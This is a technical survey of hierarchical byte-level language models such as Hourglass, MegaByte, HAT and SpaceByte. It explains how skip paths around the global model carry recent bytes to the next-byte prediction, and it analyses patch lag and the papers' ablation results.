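# Skip paths around the global model in hourglass and byte-latent language models

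## Two routes from the bytes read to the next byte

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Most current models work on tokens, which are frequent strings such as short words and word endings. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens beforehand. A byte-level language model works directly on bytes, each of which takes one of 256 values. In English text, each letter, space or punctuation mark fills one byte. A byte-level model needs no tokenizer, but its sequences are several times longer, and running a large network in full at every byte takes a lot of computation.

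In a hierarchical byte-level model, a large network called the *global model* runs once per *patch*, a group of consecutive bytes that it handles as one position. Smaller networks before and after the global model run on every byte. Information about the text so far can reach the next-byte prediction through the global model or through a direct connection between the smaller networks. An analysis of the global model alone would miss information that travels only along the direct connection, even though the global model holds most of the parameters and is therefore the natural place to look for what the whole model computes.

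### Predicting bytes, and what it costs

A byte-level model reads the bytes x₁ to xᵢ₋₁ and outputs 256 probabilities, one for each value that xᵢ could take. Training adjusts the parameters so that the byte that actually follows gets a higher probability. To write text, the model draws a byte from its own probabilities, appends it and repeats. The usual score is *bits per byte* (BPB), the average negative log₂ probability of the true next byte over N bytes:

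BPB = −(1/N) · Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Lower scores are better. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all 256 values scores 8, and one that always gives the true byte a probability of one half scores 1. Maliyawala and Lisal (2026), in *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, trained a hierarchical model of 350 million parameters that scored 0.99 on ordinary text and 0.66 on program code. These scores are averages, and some bytes are much harder to predict than others. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, give the example of a question about who composed the Magic Flute, where the first byte of the answer is hard to predict but the rest of "Mozart" is comparatively easy after "M".

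BPB also allows comparisons with token models, since one can divide a token model's total loss by the number of bytes in the text. But the figures depend heavily on the test conditions. Maliyawala and Lisal scored the same token model on code at 0.600 within its training context length and at 0.843 beyond it. Scores from different papers are therefore a poor basis for ranking designs.

Most of these networks are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each position in the sequence and updates these vectors layer by layer. Attention layers move information between positions. For each position, they compute a weighted average of vectors from that position and earlier ones, with weights that depend on how well the contents match. Feedforward layers then process each position separately. Both kinds of layer have a residual connection, which adds the layer's output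 to its input instead of replacing the input (x becomes x + f(x)), so the information already in the vector is preserved. A residual connection can also span a whole block of layers, which gives information a path around the block.

Attention over the full context compares every position with all earlier ones, so its work grows with the square of the sequence length. In big models, however, the feedforward layers are the larger expense, because they do the same heavy arithmetic at each position. Yu, Simig and colleagues (2023), in *MEGABYTE*, put the quadratic part of attention at only 1.4% of the operations in the GPT-3 architecture. By their estimate a network with m parameters needs about 2mT operations for T positions. If the m_g parameters of a global model run only once per patch of P bytes, while m_l local parameters run on every byte, the total becomes

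2T · (m_g/P + m_l)

and most of the saving comes from dividing m_g by P. In the model of Maliyawala and Lisal, with patches of four bytes, the global model has 17 times the parameters of the local decoder but costs only 4.6 times as much per byte.

In *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025) measured the benefit of this saving by comparing models that used nearly the same number of operations per byte. Within that limit, a token-based transformer could have 760 million parameters and scored 0.756 bits per byte (BPB) on English web text. A plain byte-level transformer could have 210 million and scored 0.859. H-Net, their hierarchical byte-level model, had 680 million and scored 0.755.

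### The common layout

*Scratchpad Patching* (Zheng, Bashlovkina and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan that most of the published designs share, though they differ in many details and in almost all of their names. A *local encoder* of a few layers turns each byte into a vector that also depends on the bytes before it. A pooling step makes one vector out of each patch, for instance by averaging the byte vectors or keeping one of them. The global model processes this shorter sequence. An upsampling step brings the result back to one vector per byte, in the simplest case by repeating each patch's output at every byte it serves. A *local decoder*, also of a few layers, then computes the probabilities of the 256 possible values of the next byte.

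The *coarse stream* consists of the patch-level vectors that enter, pass through and leave the global model. A *coarse vector* is the global model's output for one patch, as the local decoder receives it.

A *skip path* is any connection that carries byte-level states to the local decoder without passing through the global model. In Zheng and colleagues' design, the decoder's input at each byte is the sum of the current coarse vector and the encoder's vector for that byte. Maliyawala and Lisal's decoder instead gets a fresh embedding of the preceding byte, looked up in a table of 256 vectors, which a linear layer combines with the coarse vector. This connection is also a skip path, but it carries only that embedding and no encoder states.

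The layout goes back to the U-Net, a network that Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox published in 2015 for outlining structures in biomedical images. It shrinks the image in stages, expands it again, and passes fine detail directly from the shrinking side to the expanding side.

*Bypass* means using a skip path to supply information for the next-byte prediction. You can find a skip path by reading the code, but you have to test a trained model to learn whether it relies on that path, and for what.

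### One phrase in patches of four

Suppose the text begins with "new product!". These twelve bytes make three patches of four: "new␣", "prod" and "uct!", where ␣ marks the space. The table shows how the model processes the phrase, one prediction at a time.

| Byte to predict | Bytes that have passed through the global model | Bytes read since |
|---|---|---|
| n | none | none |
| e | none | n |
| w | none | ne |
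| ␣ | none | new |
| p | new␣ | none |
| r | new␣ | p |
| o | new␣ | pr |
| d | new␣ | pro |
| u | new␣prod | none |
| c | new␣prod | u |
| t | new␣prod | uc |
| ! | new␣prod | uct |

The right-hand column lists the *recent bytes*, which are the bytes read since the last one that the current coarse vector could depend on. At the start of each patch there are none, and the global model has had access to every byte the decoder has. Three bytes later, there are three recent bytes that the global model has not yet processed. When the model has to predict the "d" in "product", the coarse stream does not contain the information that the word so far is "pro".

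### The timing rule

The lag arises because, in every model of this type, a coarse vector may not depend on any byte it helps to predict. The same coarse vector is used to predict every byte in a patch, including the first, so it can't depend on any of them. Later predictions in the patch therefore use a vector that doesn't reflect the patch's earlier bytes.

*Hierarchical Transformers Are More Efficient Language Models* (Nawrot, Tworkowski and colleagues, 2021) works out how far Hourglass, an early model with this layout, must shift its input. A language model shifts its input right by one position so that it predicts each byte from the ones before. For groups of k positions, Hourglass shifts the sequence by a further k−1 just before pooling, and the paper argues that any smaller shift leaks bytes the model is supposed to predict. For example, if k = 4 and the text begins "new produ", a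 total shift of three instead of four gives the pooled groups "000n", "ew␣p" and "rodu", with zeros as padding. The second group is supposed to help predict "prod", but it already contains the "p". Such a model could score very well in training but would be useless for writing, because the "p" would not have been generated yet.

Yu and colleagues get the same result by padding the front of the global model's input with one whole patch, while Maliyawala and Lisal leave the input unchanged and delay the output by one patch. Zheng and colleagues also follow the same rule, but state it in terms of the byte just read. The last byte of a patch can use that patch's own coarse vector, because the next prediction belongs to the following patch, but every earlier byte has to use the previous patch's vector. Zheng and colleagues call the resulting gap *patch lag*.

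For equal patches of n bytes the arithmetic is short. The first prediction in a patch has a lag of 0 bytes, the second a lag of 1, and the last a lag of n−1. The average is

(0 + 1 + … + (n−1)) / n = (n−1)/2

which gives 1.5 bytes for patches of four, 3.5 for patches of eight and 7.5 for patches of sixteen.

Many newer models use patches of unequal length, and then the average patch size understates the lag, because long patches contain more of the bytes. If patches of 1 and 15 bytes alternate, the mean length is 8, but the mean lag per byte is about 6.6, compared with 3.5 if every patch had 8 bytes. The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) of Pagnoni and colleagues starts a new patch wherever a small auxiliary model's prediction of the next byte is uncertain. In one of their examples, the name "George R.R. Martin" is split into a patch with the single letter "G" and another with all the rest. When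 the final "n" is predicted, the global model has not yet processed the sixteen bytes before it. But the patch is that long because the auxiliary model could predict those bytes with little uncertainty, so this method puts the longest lags where a small network can probably manage alone.

The effect of the lag can be estimated from models of about 2 billion parameters that Zheng and colleagues trained with different patch sizes. A model that ran in full on every byte averaged 54.1% accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with 52.9% for patches of four bytes, 52.2% for eight and 48.0% for sixteen. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the full model's success rate was 26.3%, compared with 28.1%, 24.1% and 18.2% for the same three patch sizes. Patches of four did no harm on the programming problems, but patches of sixteen were clearly worse on both measures.

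Larger patches also reduce computation because the global model runs less often, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the lag. The same team's remedy comes closer to isolating it. Inside a patch, at bytes where the next one is uncertain, they pool the bytes read so far and run the global model on them to refresh the coarse vector. With sixteen-byte patches, this raised the benchmark average from 48.0% to 54.2% and the MBPP rate from 18.2% to 27.5%. The refreshes require extra computation, but at equal training computation, refreshing still matched or improved BPB for three of the four ways of cutting patches that the team tried, all except H-Net's learned cuts. The team trained each configuration only once. Out-of-date coarse vectors seem to account for a good part of the loss, if not all of it.

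Yu and colleagues report a related observation in their model, MegaByte. Its loss rises towards the end of each patch, which they attribute to heavier reliance on the weaker local network. Their explanation is plausible because MegaByte cuts its patches at fixed intervals, regardless of where words begin, so the later bytes of a patch should be no harder to predict inherently than the earlier ones.

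### What a local route can supply

The skip path is the only route from the most recent bytes to the output, however large the global model is. The coarse vector computed after "new␣" can carry a forecast in which "product" and "process" are both likely, but it can't reflect the bytes "prod" that were read afterwards. Only a byte-level component can combine the forecast with those bytes, and Nawrot and colleagues show that a model with no byte-level layers loses expressive power.

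A local route can also supply older bytes that the global model has already processed. The *reach* of the local layers is the number of bytes they can draw on without the global model. In the decoder of Maliyawala and Lisal, attention at each layer covers the last 64 positions, including the current one. The second layer can look 63 positions back, to a vector that the first layer built from positions up to 63 further back. With the one-byte shift of the input, the reach is 2·64 − 1 = 127 bytes. The lag in that model never exceeds three, so once the text is long enough, at least 124 of those 127 bytes have also gone through the global model, and the decoder can get information about them by either route. BLT's local layers have a window of 512 bytes that can also cross patch borders. In the basic version of MegaByte, the local model covers only the current patch.

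The skip path carries more than bytes if it starts from the local encoder's output. The features the encoder has computed can amount to a good part of a prediction. BLT's encoder, for example, looks up an extra embedding for each string of three to eight bytes that ends at the current position, so its input at the "d" of "product" includes an embedding for "prod" (hash collisions aside). Zheng and colleagues attach a prediction layer directly to the encoder's output, which yields next-byte probabilities before the global model contributes. They use these probabilities to decide when to refresh the coarse vector.

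In such designs, the encoder's states serve both the decoder and the global model. Hwang and colleagues use the encoder to preserve fine detail for the decoder and to compress the input for the global model, and *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (2026) describes the same double use. A feature that helps the global model is therefore often available to the decoder directly as well. Under the timing rule, any use the decoder makes of the recent bytes must bypass the global model. For older bytes and encoder features, the architecture doesn't determine which route a trained model relies on, so that has to be measured on the model itself.

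## The hourglass transformer: a residual around the shortened layers

Hourglass has the simplest kind of skip path, a single residual connection around the whole global model. Nawrot and colleagues designed it to help transformers process long sequences more efficiently, and they tested it on both text and images. Its *vanilla layers* run at full resolution, with one vector per byte. Its *shortened layers* form the global model and run on a sequence that pooling has shortened by a *shorten factor* k.

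### From bytes to groups of three and back

Take k = 3 and the text "new product!", whose twelve bytes now make the patches "new", "␣pr", "odu" and "ct!". The model processes them in seven steps:

1. It shifts the input right by one position and looks up a vector for each byte. The position that has to predict "r" therefore receives the vector for "p".
2. The first full-resolution layers, which are the local encoder, update these vectors. Their attention covers all earlier positions, so the vector at the "r" position can now reflect the whole of "new␣p".
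3. The model duplicates the sequence. It sets one copy aside and shifts the other right by k − 1 = 2 more positions, as the timing rule requires.
4. Pooling turns each group of three vectors in the shifted copy into one vector. The first group is padding, and the other three hold the vectors for "new", "␣pr" and "odu".
5. The shortened layers process the four pooled vectors.
6. Upsampling expands the four outputs to twelve vectors again, three from each.
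7. The model adds the copy it had set aside. The remaining full-resolution layers, which are the local decoder, process the sums, and a last linear layer turns the results into next-byte probabilities.

The copy from step 3 is the skip path. At the "r" position it supplies the recent bytes "␣p", along with whatever the encoder has computed from "new".

The released implementation, Trax's *hourglass.py*, duplicates the vectors before the second shift and adds the unchanged copy back after the upsampling. Both terms of the sum come straight out of a layer normalisation, which brings each vector to a standard scale, so neither route starts training with much larger numbers than the other. The encoder and decoder layers also have residual connections, so the vector for the last byte read can travel from the input to the output layer through only additions and normalisations. The code can also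 nest one hourglass inside another, with a separate duplication and addition at each level.

Pooling determines the global model's input. The simplest method averages the three vectors. An average is the same in any order, so the difference between "new" and "wen" is preserved only if the encoder has already represented it in the vectors. Linear pooling keeps the order by joining the three vectors end to end and multiplying the result by a learned matrix. But it did worse than averaging on enwik8, a benchmark made up of the first 100 million bytes of English Wikipedia, with 1.159 bits per character (here, a byte) against 1.129. The best result, 1.124, came from averaging and then adding an attention step in which the averaged vector collects further information from the byte-level vectors.

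### Three ways to upsample

*Repeat* upsampling copies each output of the global model k times, so all positions in a patch get the same coarse vector. *Linear* upsampling multiplies each output by k different learned matrices, one for each position in the patch, so the first byte can receive a different vector from the third. These matrices are the same for every patch, regardless of its content.

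*Attention* upsampling does respond to content. Each byte position forms a query, and the match between the query and the global model's outputs determines how much of each output the position receives. In the paper's notation, x stands for the byte-level vectors just before pooling (not for the bytes themselves) and x′ for the outputs of the shortened layers:

result = U(x, x′) + Attention(Q = U(x, x′), K = V = x′)

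U(x, x′) = x + LinearUpsampling(x′)

A feedforward layer with its own residual connection follows. The first term of U, the plain x, is the skip path, which carries byte-level information directly to the decoder. The second term adds the coarse stream, and the attention term adds more of it. Because x is also part of the query Q, it influences which coarse vectors the decoder receives, including those of earlier patches. For example, a position with "␣p" in its query could draw on a different mixture of coarse vectors than one with "␣q", even though the global model's outputs are the same.

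Nawrot and colleagues also tried the simpler choice U(x, x′) = x, so that the coarse stream enters only through the attention term. They compared four versions on enwik8, with 24 shortened layers at k = 4 and two full-resolution layers on each side. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, they used a smaller model with k = 3 and measured bits per colour value.

| Upsampling | enwik8 | CIFAR-10 |
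|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 1.148 | 3.062 |
| Linear | 1.163 | 3.020 |
| Attention, U(x, x′) = x | 1.145 | 2.967 |
| Attention, U(x, x′) = x + LinearUpsampling(x′) | 1.132 | 3.012 |

The four versions differ by at most 0.031 bits on text. The attention versions also run an extra attention layer and an extra feedforward layer at every byte, so part of their advantage may come from the additional computation. Putting coarse information into the query helped on text (1.132 against 1.145) but hurt on images. All four versions keep the residual connection, so the experiment compares ways of joining the coarse stream to the skip path but does not measure how much the skip path contributes.

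### Why the model needs layers at full resolution

One could save more computation by pooling the input at once and leaving out the full-resolution layers. Nawrot and colleagues explain why this damages the model. If all the context has to come through the shortened layers, the prediction can depend only on complete earlier patches, and not on every byte read so far. With x₁ to xₙ standing for bytes again, and ⌊ ⌋ for rounding down, the probability of a text becomes

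P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | x₁, …, x_m), where m = k·⌊(i−1)/k⌋

For k = 3, the fourth, fifth and sixth bytes all have m = 3. The model predicts each of them from the first three bytes, independently of the other two.

Suppose the next patch is either "cat" or "dog", with equal probability. A model that predicts the letters independently does best by giving probability 1/2 each to "c" and "d" for the first letter, "a" and "o" for the second, and "t" and "g" for the third. This spreads its probability evenly over eight strings, including "cog" and "dat", so "cat" and "dog" get only 1/8 each. Its loss on the patch is 3 bits, whereas a model that predicts each letter from the ones before it would have a loss of 1 bit.

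But this formula leaves out the residual connection, which changes the result. Even without any full-resolution layers, the skip path carries the embedding of the last byte read. In a case like "cat" and "dog", that single byte can remove the entire penalty, because "c" determines the second letter and "a" determines the third. The last byte is not enough when the useful one is further back, and the paper's appendix includes a task designed to show this.

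The task's text consists of chunks of the form L#L, where L is a random letter and # is a fixed symbol, as in A#AC#CD#DB#B. The first letter of a chunk is unpredictable, but the second byte is always # and the third repeats the first. An ordinary transformer can learn to copy the letter from two positions back, so it gets two bytes out of three right, which is the 66% that Nawrot and colleagues give.

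When a model with k = 3 and no full-resolution layers processes A#AB#BC#C, the pooled groups after the two shifts are 000, A#A and B#B. The table shows the information available for the second chunk.

| Byte to predict | From the skip path | From the global model |
|---|---|---|
| B | A | A#A |
| # | B | A#A |
| B | # | A#A |

When the model has to repeat the B, neither route supplies it. The B entered the skip path one position earlier, and only attention at full resolution could move it to where it is needed. The model has to guess the third byte of every chunk as well as the first.

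Nawrot and colleagues conclude that such a model can't exceed 50% accuracy if there are at least two symbols to choose from. That bound needs a correction. With V equally likely letters, and counting lucky guesses, the best expected accuracy is (2 + 1/V)/3 for the ordinary model and (1 + 2/V)/3 for the shortened one. The shortened model can therefore reach 67% with two letters, and its limit doesn't fall to 50% until V = 4. With two letters, the 50% limit applies to the third byte of each chunk, not to the whole text. The argument is still sound, and with 26 letters the best expected accuracy is about 68% for the ordinary model and 36% for the shortened one.

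A single full-resolution layer solves the task, and its attention only needs to cover the last k positions. The layer can be in the encoder, where it writes the B into the vector that the skip path carries to the next position, or in the decoder, where it fetches the B from the neighbouring sum. Both solutions need the residual connection. Without it, the decoder would receive only upsampled coarse vectors, and the bytes of a patch would again be independent of one another, however many full-resolution layers the model had.

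### What the layer counts show

On real text the effect is large. Nawrot and colleagues varied the number of full-resolution layers before and after the global model, and measured the loss on validation data:

| Layers (before, after) | enwik8 | Gain over (0, 0) on enwik8 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.460 | – | 3.429 |
| (2, 0) | 1.189 | 0.271 | 3.035 |
| (0, 2) | 1.176 | 0.284 | 3.108 |
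| (1, 1) | 1.171 | 0.289 | 3.012 |
| (2, 2) | 1.128 | 0.332 | 2.966 |

Adding the first two full-resolution layers lowers the loss on enwik8 by 0.27 to 0.29 bits, depending on their placement, and going from (1, 1) to (2, 2) lowers it by a further 0.043. The (0, 0) model already receives the last byte read through the residual connection. With k = 3, it would lack one recent byte at the last position of each patch and none at the other two positions. The missing bytes may not explain all of the (0, 0) model's higher loss, because it also pools embeddings that no encoder has processed.

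Computation is another confounder, because every full-resolution layer adds work at each byte. Nawrot and colleagues name this as one reason for the improvement. The fall from 1.460 to 1.128 therefore reflects both extra information and extra computation. The three models with two full-resolution layers make a fairer comparison, and they differ by at most 0.018 bits on text. Nawrot and colleagues repeated only the baseline of each ablation, three times, and ran everything else once, so the 0.005-bit lead of (1, 1) over (0, 2) may be due to chance.

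The (0, 2) and (2, 0) models perform almost equally well on text, although their skip paths carry different information. The (0, 2) model has no encoder, so its skip path carries just one byte's embedding at each position, and the decoder has to gather and combine the embeddings. The (2, 0) model has no decoder layers after the sum, so its encoder has to do most of the byte-level processing first, and the skip path carries the results. On images, the (2, 0) model is clearly better.

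No row of this table removes the residual connection either. Removing it would cut off all recent bytes at once and almost certainly raise the loss a good deal, but the size of that rise wouldn't show whether the model also uses the skip path for bytes that the global model has processed.

### Attention over the whole context

That second use is possible in Hourglass. By default, its full-resolution layers use the same kind of attention as its shortened layers, limited in distance only by the sequence length, which was 2,048 bytes in the enwik8 ablations. The local layers can therefore reach the whole context, whereas those in Maliyawala and Lisal's model could reach only 127 bytes. The encoder can bring a name from a thousand bytes ago into its vector at the current position and pass it to the decoder, or the decoder can retrieve the name with its own attention. Neither path includes the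 global model, so information from distant bytes can bypass it too. The copying task requires attention over only k positions, so the wider reach is a design choice that isn't needed for the expressivity argument.

The local networks are also not small compared with the global model. The Hourglass that scored 0.98 on the enwik8 test set has four full-resolution layers, eight shortened layers at k = 3, then four more full-resolution layers. Each shortened layer runs once for every three bytes, so each byte takes 8 full-resolution layer passes and an average of 8/3 shortened ones. About three quarters of the layer passes are therefore at full resolution, excluding the pooling and upsampling layers.

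The plain transformers that served as baselines give an idea of how far such layers can get on their own. They have no pooling and no global model. On the enwik8 validation set, six layers reached 1.182, ten reached 1.128 and fourteen reached 1.102. For comparison, Nawrot and colleagues kept two full-resolution layers on each side and k = 3, and varied the depth of the global model:

| Shortened layers | enwik8 |
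|---|---|
| 1 | 1.164 |
| 4 | 1.134 |
| 8 | 1.111 |
| 16 | 1.096 |

The global model clearly contributes, since sixteen shortened layers do better than one by 0.068 bits. But the plain six-layer network, which has no coarse stream, comes within 0.086 bits of the best model in this series. The comparison is only approximate, because the plain network has two more full-resolution layers than the Hourglass models and the paper gives no score for a plain network with four. It suggests that full-resolution layers with access to the whole context could supply most of the prediction, but it doesn't show whether they do so inside a trained Hourglass. The training loss depends only on the probability of the next byte and doesn't favour either route.

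There is weak evidence that models with more full-resolution layers rely less on the coarse stream. Raising the shorten factor k from 2 to 3 makes the coarse vectors staler and the global model run less often. With two full-resolution layers on each side, this raised the loss from 1.116 to 1.124. With four on each side, the loss rose from 1.098 to 1.101, and with five it was practically unchanged, at 1.096 and 1.095. The number of shortened layers also varied between these models, and differences this small could be noise. However, the increase also shrank with more full-resolution layers in a second set of models, trained with k drawn at random from 2 and 3 at each step. Their losses were 0.012, 0.008 and 0.005 bits higher when tested at k = 3 than at k = 2.

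### Dynamic pooling keeps the sum

Fixed groups cut through words at arbitrary places. A follow-up by the same first author, Nawrot, Chorowski and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Transformers with Dynamic Token Pooling*, replaced them with segments of variable length and left the skip path as it was. If h_t is the encoder's vector at position t and u_t the upsampled coarse vector, the decoder starts from

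h_t + u_t

where h_t is the skip term, which the paper calls the "highway" representation. Pooling is by average and upsampling by repetition, so the attention upsampling of the original model is gone. The value of u_t changes when a segment ends, instead of after every k positions. The team tried several ways to place the boundaries, among them a cut after each space and a small network that predicts boundaries from h_t. With the predictor, the encoder's vectors serve three purposes: the decoder receives them directly, the global model receives their averages, and they determine where the segments end.

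The experiments used character-level models with two encoder layers, eight shortened layers and two decoder layers. On text8, an English benchmark in lower case with the digits spelt out, a plain transformer scored 1.143 bits per character and a model with fixed groups of four characters scored 1.166. Cutting after spaces gave 1.133, even though the segments were longer, at 5.7 characters on average. Each figure is the average of three runs, and cutting after spaces was statistically significantly better than both alternatives.

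These longer segments leave more of each prediction to the skip path. The average number of recent characters is at least 2.35, compared with 1.5 for fixed groups of four. The model still predicted better, probably because a cut after the space gives the decoder an up-to-date coarse vector for the first letter of the next word, where Nawrot and colleagues found that uncertainty tends to be high. As with BLT's patches, the longest lags then fall on letters that are easier to predict. In Finnish, however, where cuts at spaces gave segments of 7.9 characters, the method scored 0.955, worse than the plain transformer's 0.945.

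In the same experiments, the team tested how much detail the coarse stream needs by passing the global model only each segment's last vector instead of the segment's average. Information about the segment's other characters could then reach the decoder only through that vector, if the encoder's attention had put it there, or through the skip path. With cuts after spaces, the coarse stream was built from one character position per word, yet the loss on text8 rose by only 0.011 bits, from 1.133 to 1.144. With fixed pairs, it rose from 1.149 to 1.180. Because h_t stayed in the sum throughout, the results don't show how much of the missing detail came from the last vector and how much came from the skip path.

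## MegaByte and SpaceByte: a local path within one patch and a local path across patches

In Hourglass, the local layers can attend to the whole context, so information from even distant bytes can reach the output without passing through the global model. MegaByte narrows this skip path to the few bytes already read in the current patch. SpaceByte widens it again to thousands of bytes. SpaceByte also adds the global model's output at only some byte positions, so the other positions can receive that output only through local attention.

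### MegaByte's local input

MegaByte has no local encoder. It looks up an embedding for each byte and joins the P embeddings of a patch end to end to form the global model's input. The coarse vector that comes out also splits into P pieces, one for each byte to predict. If k is the number of the patch and p the position within it, both counted from 0, the local decoder starts from

h(k, p) = W · g(k, p) + E(x_{kP+p−1})

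Here g(k, p) is piece p of the coarse vector, W is a learned matrix that projects it to the decoder's width, and E looks up the preceding byte in the decoder's own embedding table. The skip path consists only of the E term, which carries the identity of one byte and no encoder states. The decoder is a small transformer that runs on the P positions of the patch, and in the basic version it attends only to positions within that patch.

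In this formula, the first position of a patch receives the last byte of the previous patch. In Yu and colleagues' pseudocode, it receives padding instead, so the skip path supplies only the earlier bytes of the current patch. With patches of four bytes and the text "new product!", such a model predicts the "p" from the coarse vector alone and the "d" from coarse information plus the bytes "pro". The skip path reaches back at most P − 1 bytes, which is seven for the eight-byte patches used on text.

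All other information about the context has to pass through the global model. On PG-19, a collection of English books from before 1919, Yu and colleagues found that the probability assigned to the true byte keeps rising throughout a context of 8,192 bytes. The local decoder's context is much shorter than that, so most of this gain must come through the global model.

The split into pieces also affects how much coarse information each prediction gets. In the main text model, the coarse vector has 2,048 numbers, and each position directly receives 256 of them. Later positions can use local attention to read the pieces given to earlier positions in the same patch, so the last prediction can draw on all 2,048 numbers. The first has only its own 256, even though it has no recent bytes to use.

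### Cross-patch attention

An optional extension lets each local layer attend to the last r positions of the previous patch as well. Stacking layers extends the reach further, because the previous patch's vectors already contain information from the patch before it. With L layers, the decoder can go back

(L − 1) · P + r

positions from the start of the current patch. For 18 layers, patches of eight and r = 8, that makes 144 positions. The skip path now also carries bytes that the global model has already processed. Yu and colleagues added this extension so that the global model could concentrate on longer-range context.

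MegaByte also tests a convolutional encoder, which mixes neighbouring bytes before the model forms patches. The encoder's output goes only to the global model, so the skip path is unchanged.

### The component ablation

Yu and colleagues trained versions of MegaByte with one component removed or added. The full model includes cross-patch attention. They trained on technical papers in LaTeX, raw audio and ImageNet images, normally with patches of 8, 32 and 192 bytes, respectively. Scores are in bits per byte.

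| Version | LaTeX papers | Audio | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.687 | 3.477 | 3.158 |
| Without the local model | 1.263 | 5.955 | 4.768 |
| Without the global model | 1.373 | 3.659 | 3.181 |
| Without cross-patch attention | 0.678 | 3.481 | 3.259 |
| With a convolutional encoder | 0.687 | 3.475 | 3.155 |

All versions within a column had the same training compute and data. To achieve this, the team resized the remaining parts, so no row shows the effect of one removal alone.

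On text, the version without a local model has a global model of 2.3 billion parameters, three times the usual size, and patches of four bytes instead of eight. Without local layers, it presumably predicts the bytes of a patch independently, since a separate probability for every possible patch would require 256⁴ outputs, more than four billion. Its loss is 1.263, nearly twice the full model's. Its predictions lack only 1.5 recent bytes on average, so those few bytes matter a great deal. But the ablation removes the local decoder's layers together with the skip path, and the effect of removing the skip path alone could be different.

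Removing the global model raises the loss on text to 1.373. This version has 350 million parameters, slightly more than Yu and colleagues' baseline, a plain byte-level transformer that had a loss of 0.816 with a context of 1,024 bytes. The ablated model's higher loss therefore seems to come from a lack of context rather than a lack of parameters.

The paper doesn't specify whether the version without a global model kept cross-patch attention, so it is unclear how much context that version had. The scores suggest that it did keep it, so the text figure probably describes a local path somewhat wider than one patch. A loss of 1.373 bits per byte comes to about 11 bits for a patch of eight bytes, which seems too low for a model that begins every patch with no context. On images, the version without a global model also did better than the version without cross-patch attention, which would be surprising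 if it had lost both.

On images, by contrast, removing the global model worsens the score by only 0.023 bits, whereas removing cross-patch attention worsens it by 0.101, even though the version without that attention has larger networks. The image scores don't support the claim that the global model is critical, although Yu and colleagues conclude that both it and the local model are. A patch of 192 bytes covers 8 by 8 pixels, and the local layers can apparently use that square and its neighbour to predict most of what is predictable. The model sizes are uncertain, however, because the paper's configuration list includes a global model for the audio and image versions that are supposed to have none.

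On text, the model did slightly better without cross-patch attention, at 0.678 against 0.687. That version also had about 25% more parameters, so the extra parameters helped more than a second route to older bytes. The paper's main comparison also lists 0.678 for MegaByte, but the sizes given there are those of the version with cross-patch attention.

Each ablated version was a new model, so its score measures only how well the remaining parts can predict by themselves. The same is true of the plain transformers' scores in the Hourglass comparison.

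### A test on a trained MegaByte

In *strided inference*, another of the paper's experiments, the same trained model processes the text twice, with the patch borders shifted by half a patch the second time. Yu and colleagues keep only the predictions from the first half of each patch in both passes. With patches of eight bytes, each byte is then predicted from zero to three earlier bytes in its patch instead of zero to seven.

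On PG-19, this lowered the loss from 0.9079 to 0.8926 but doubled the computation. Only the predictions that used to fall late in a patch change. They make up half of the total, so they improve by about 0.031 bits on average, and their average lag drops from 5.5 bytes to 1.5. Running the global model on four more bytes of context therefore lowers the loss very little when the local decoder already has those bytes. The skip path seems to supply most of what the recent bytes can contribute in this model, at least on books.

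### The same restriction with words as patches

The Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformer (HAT) usually takes words as its patches. Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers*, cut the text after each run of whitespace. A local encoder turns every word into one vector, the global model processes the sequence of word vectors, and its output after word i serves as a forecast of word i + 1. In training, the local decoder receives the sequence

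pᵢ, x₁, x₂, x₃, …

where pᵢ is the coarse vector and x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on are the plain embeddings of the next word's bytes. Instead of adding coarse information to every byte, HAT puts the coarse vector at the front of the sequence, and the decoder's attention brings it to the later positions. After "new␣pro", the decoder has one coarse vector and the embeddings of "p", "r" and "o". This is the same restriction as in basic MegaByte, with a word in place of a fixed patch.

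Unlike MegaByte, HAT has a full local encoder, but it does not pass the encoder's states to the decoder. Attention in this encoder runs in both directions within a word, so the state at the "p" of "product" depends on "roduct". These states would leak the bytes that the decoder is supposed to predict, so Neitemeier and colleagues give the decoder the raw embeddings instead.

Keeping the local networks within one word also lets a finished model store the encoder outputs for common words and look them up, because a word gets the same output whatever comes before it. Neitemeier and colleagues expect that a modest table would cover at least 95% of words, but they haven't built one. Local attention across word borders would prevent this lookup, since a word's vector would then depend on the preceding text.

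In a comparison on web text using about the same computation for both models, MegaByte gave the true byte the highest probability 80.0% of the time. HAT did so 82.6% of the time with the same eight-byte patches, and 83.7% with words as patches. With eight-byte patches, the two models' skip paths carry practically the same bytes, so the 2.6-point gain probably comes from other differences. HAT adds a local encoder and introduces the coarse vector differently. It also divides its parameters differently, with three layers in its usual decoder at this scale, compared with 18 in MegaByte.

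The choice of score affects how important the local networks appear. In a further experiment, Neitemeier and colleagues varied the sizes of the parts. Larger local networks gave slightly higher accuracy per byte, but a larger global model gave higher accuracy per word, which counts a word only if the model gets all of its bytes right. They point out that a decoder can raise its byte accuracy just by getting better at completing words after the first few letters. Bits per byte is also an average over bytes, so better completions improve it too.

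*A Family of LLMs Liberated from Static Vocabularies* (2026) describes later HAT models, with up to 70 billion parameters, that no longer have the restriction. Their encoder attends only to earlier bytes, so its states don't leak later ones and the decoder can start from them. In every decoder block, each byte position also attends to the global model's output for the preceding word. The encoder and decoder both have a window of 768 bytes that can cross word borders. Six encoder layers and four decoder layers give a reach of 10 · 767 + 1 = 7,671 bytes, whereas the earlier decoder was limited to the current word. The local networks are still small, with about 3% of the parameters in the version built from the token model Llama 3.1 8B.

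### SpaceByte's inserted blocks

An earlier model, *SpaceByte* (Slagle, 2024), already had a local path across patches. It is an ordinary byte-level transformer with a stack of wider blocks inserted in the middle, each with an attention layer and a feedforward layer. These wider blocks are the global model, and the ordinary blocks before and after them serve as the local encoder and decoder.

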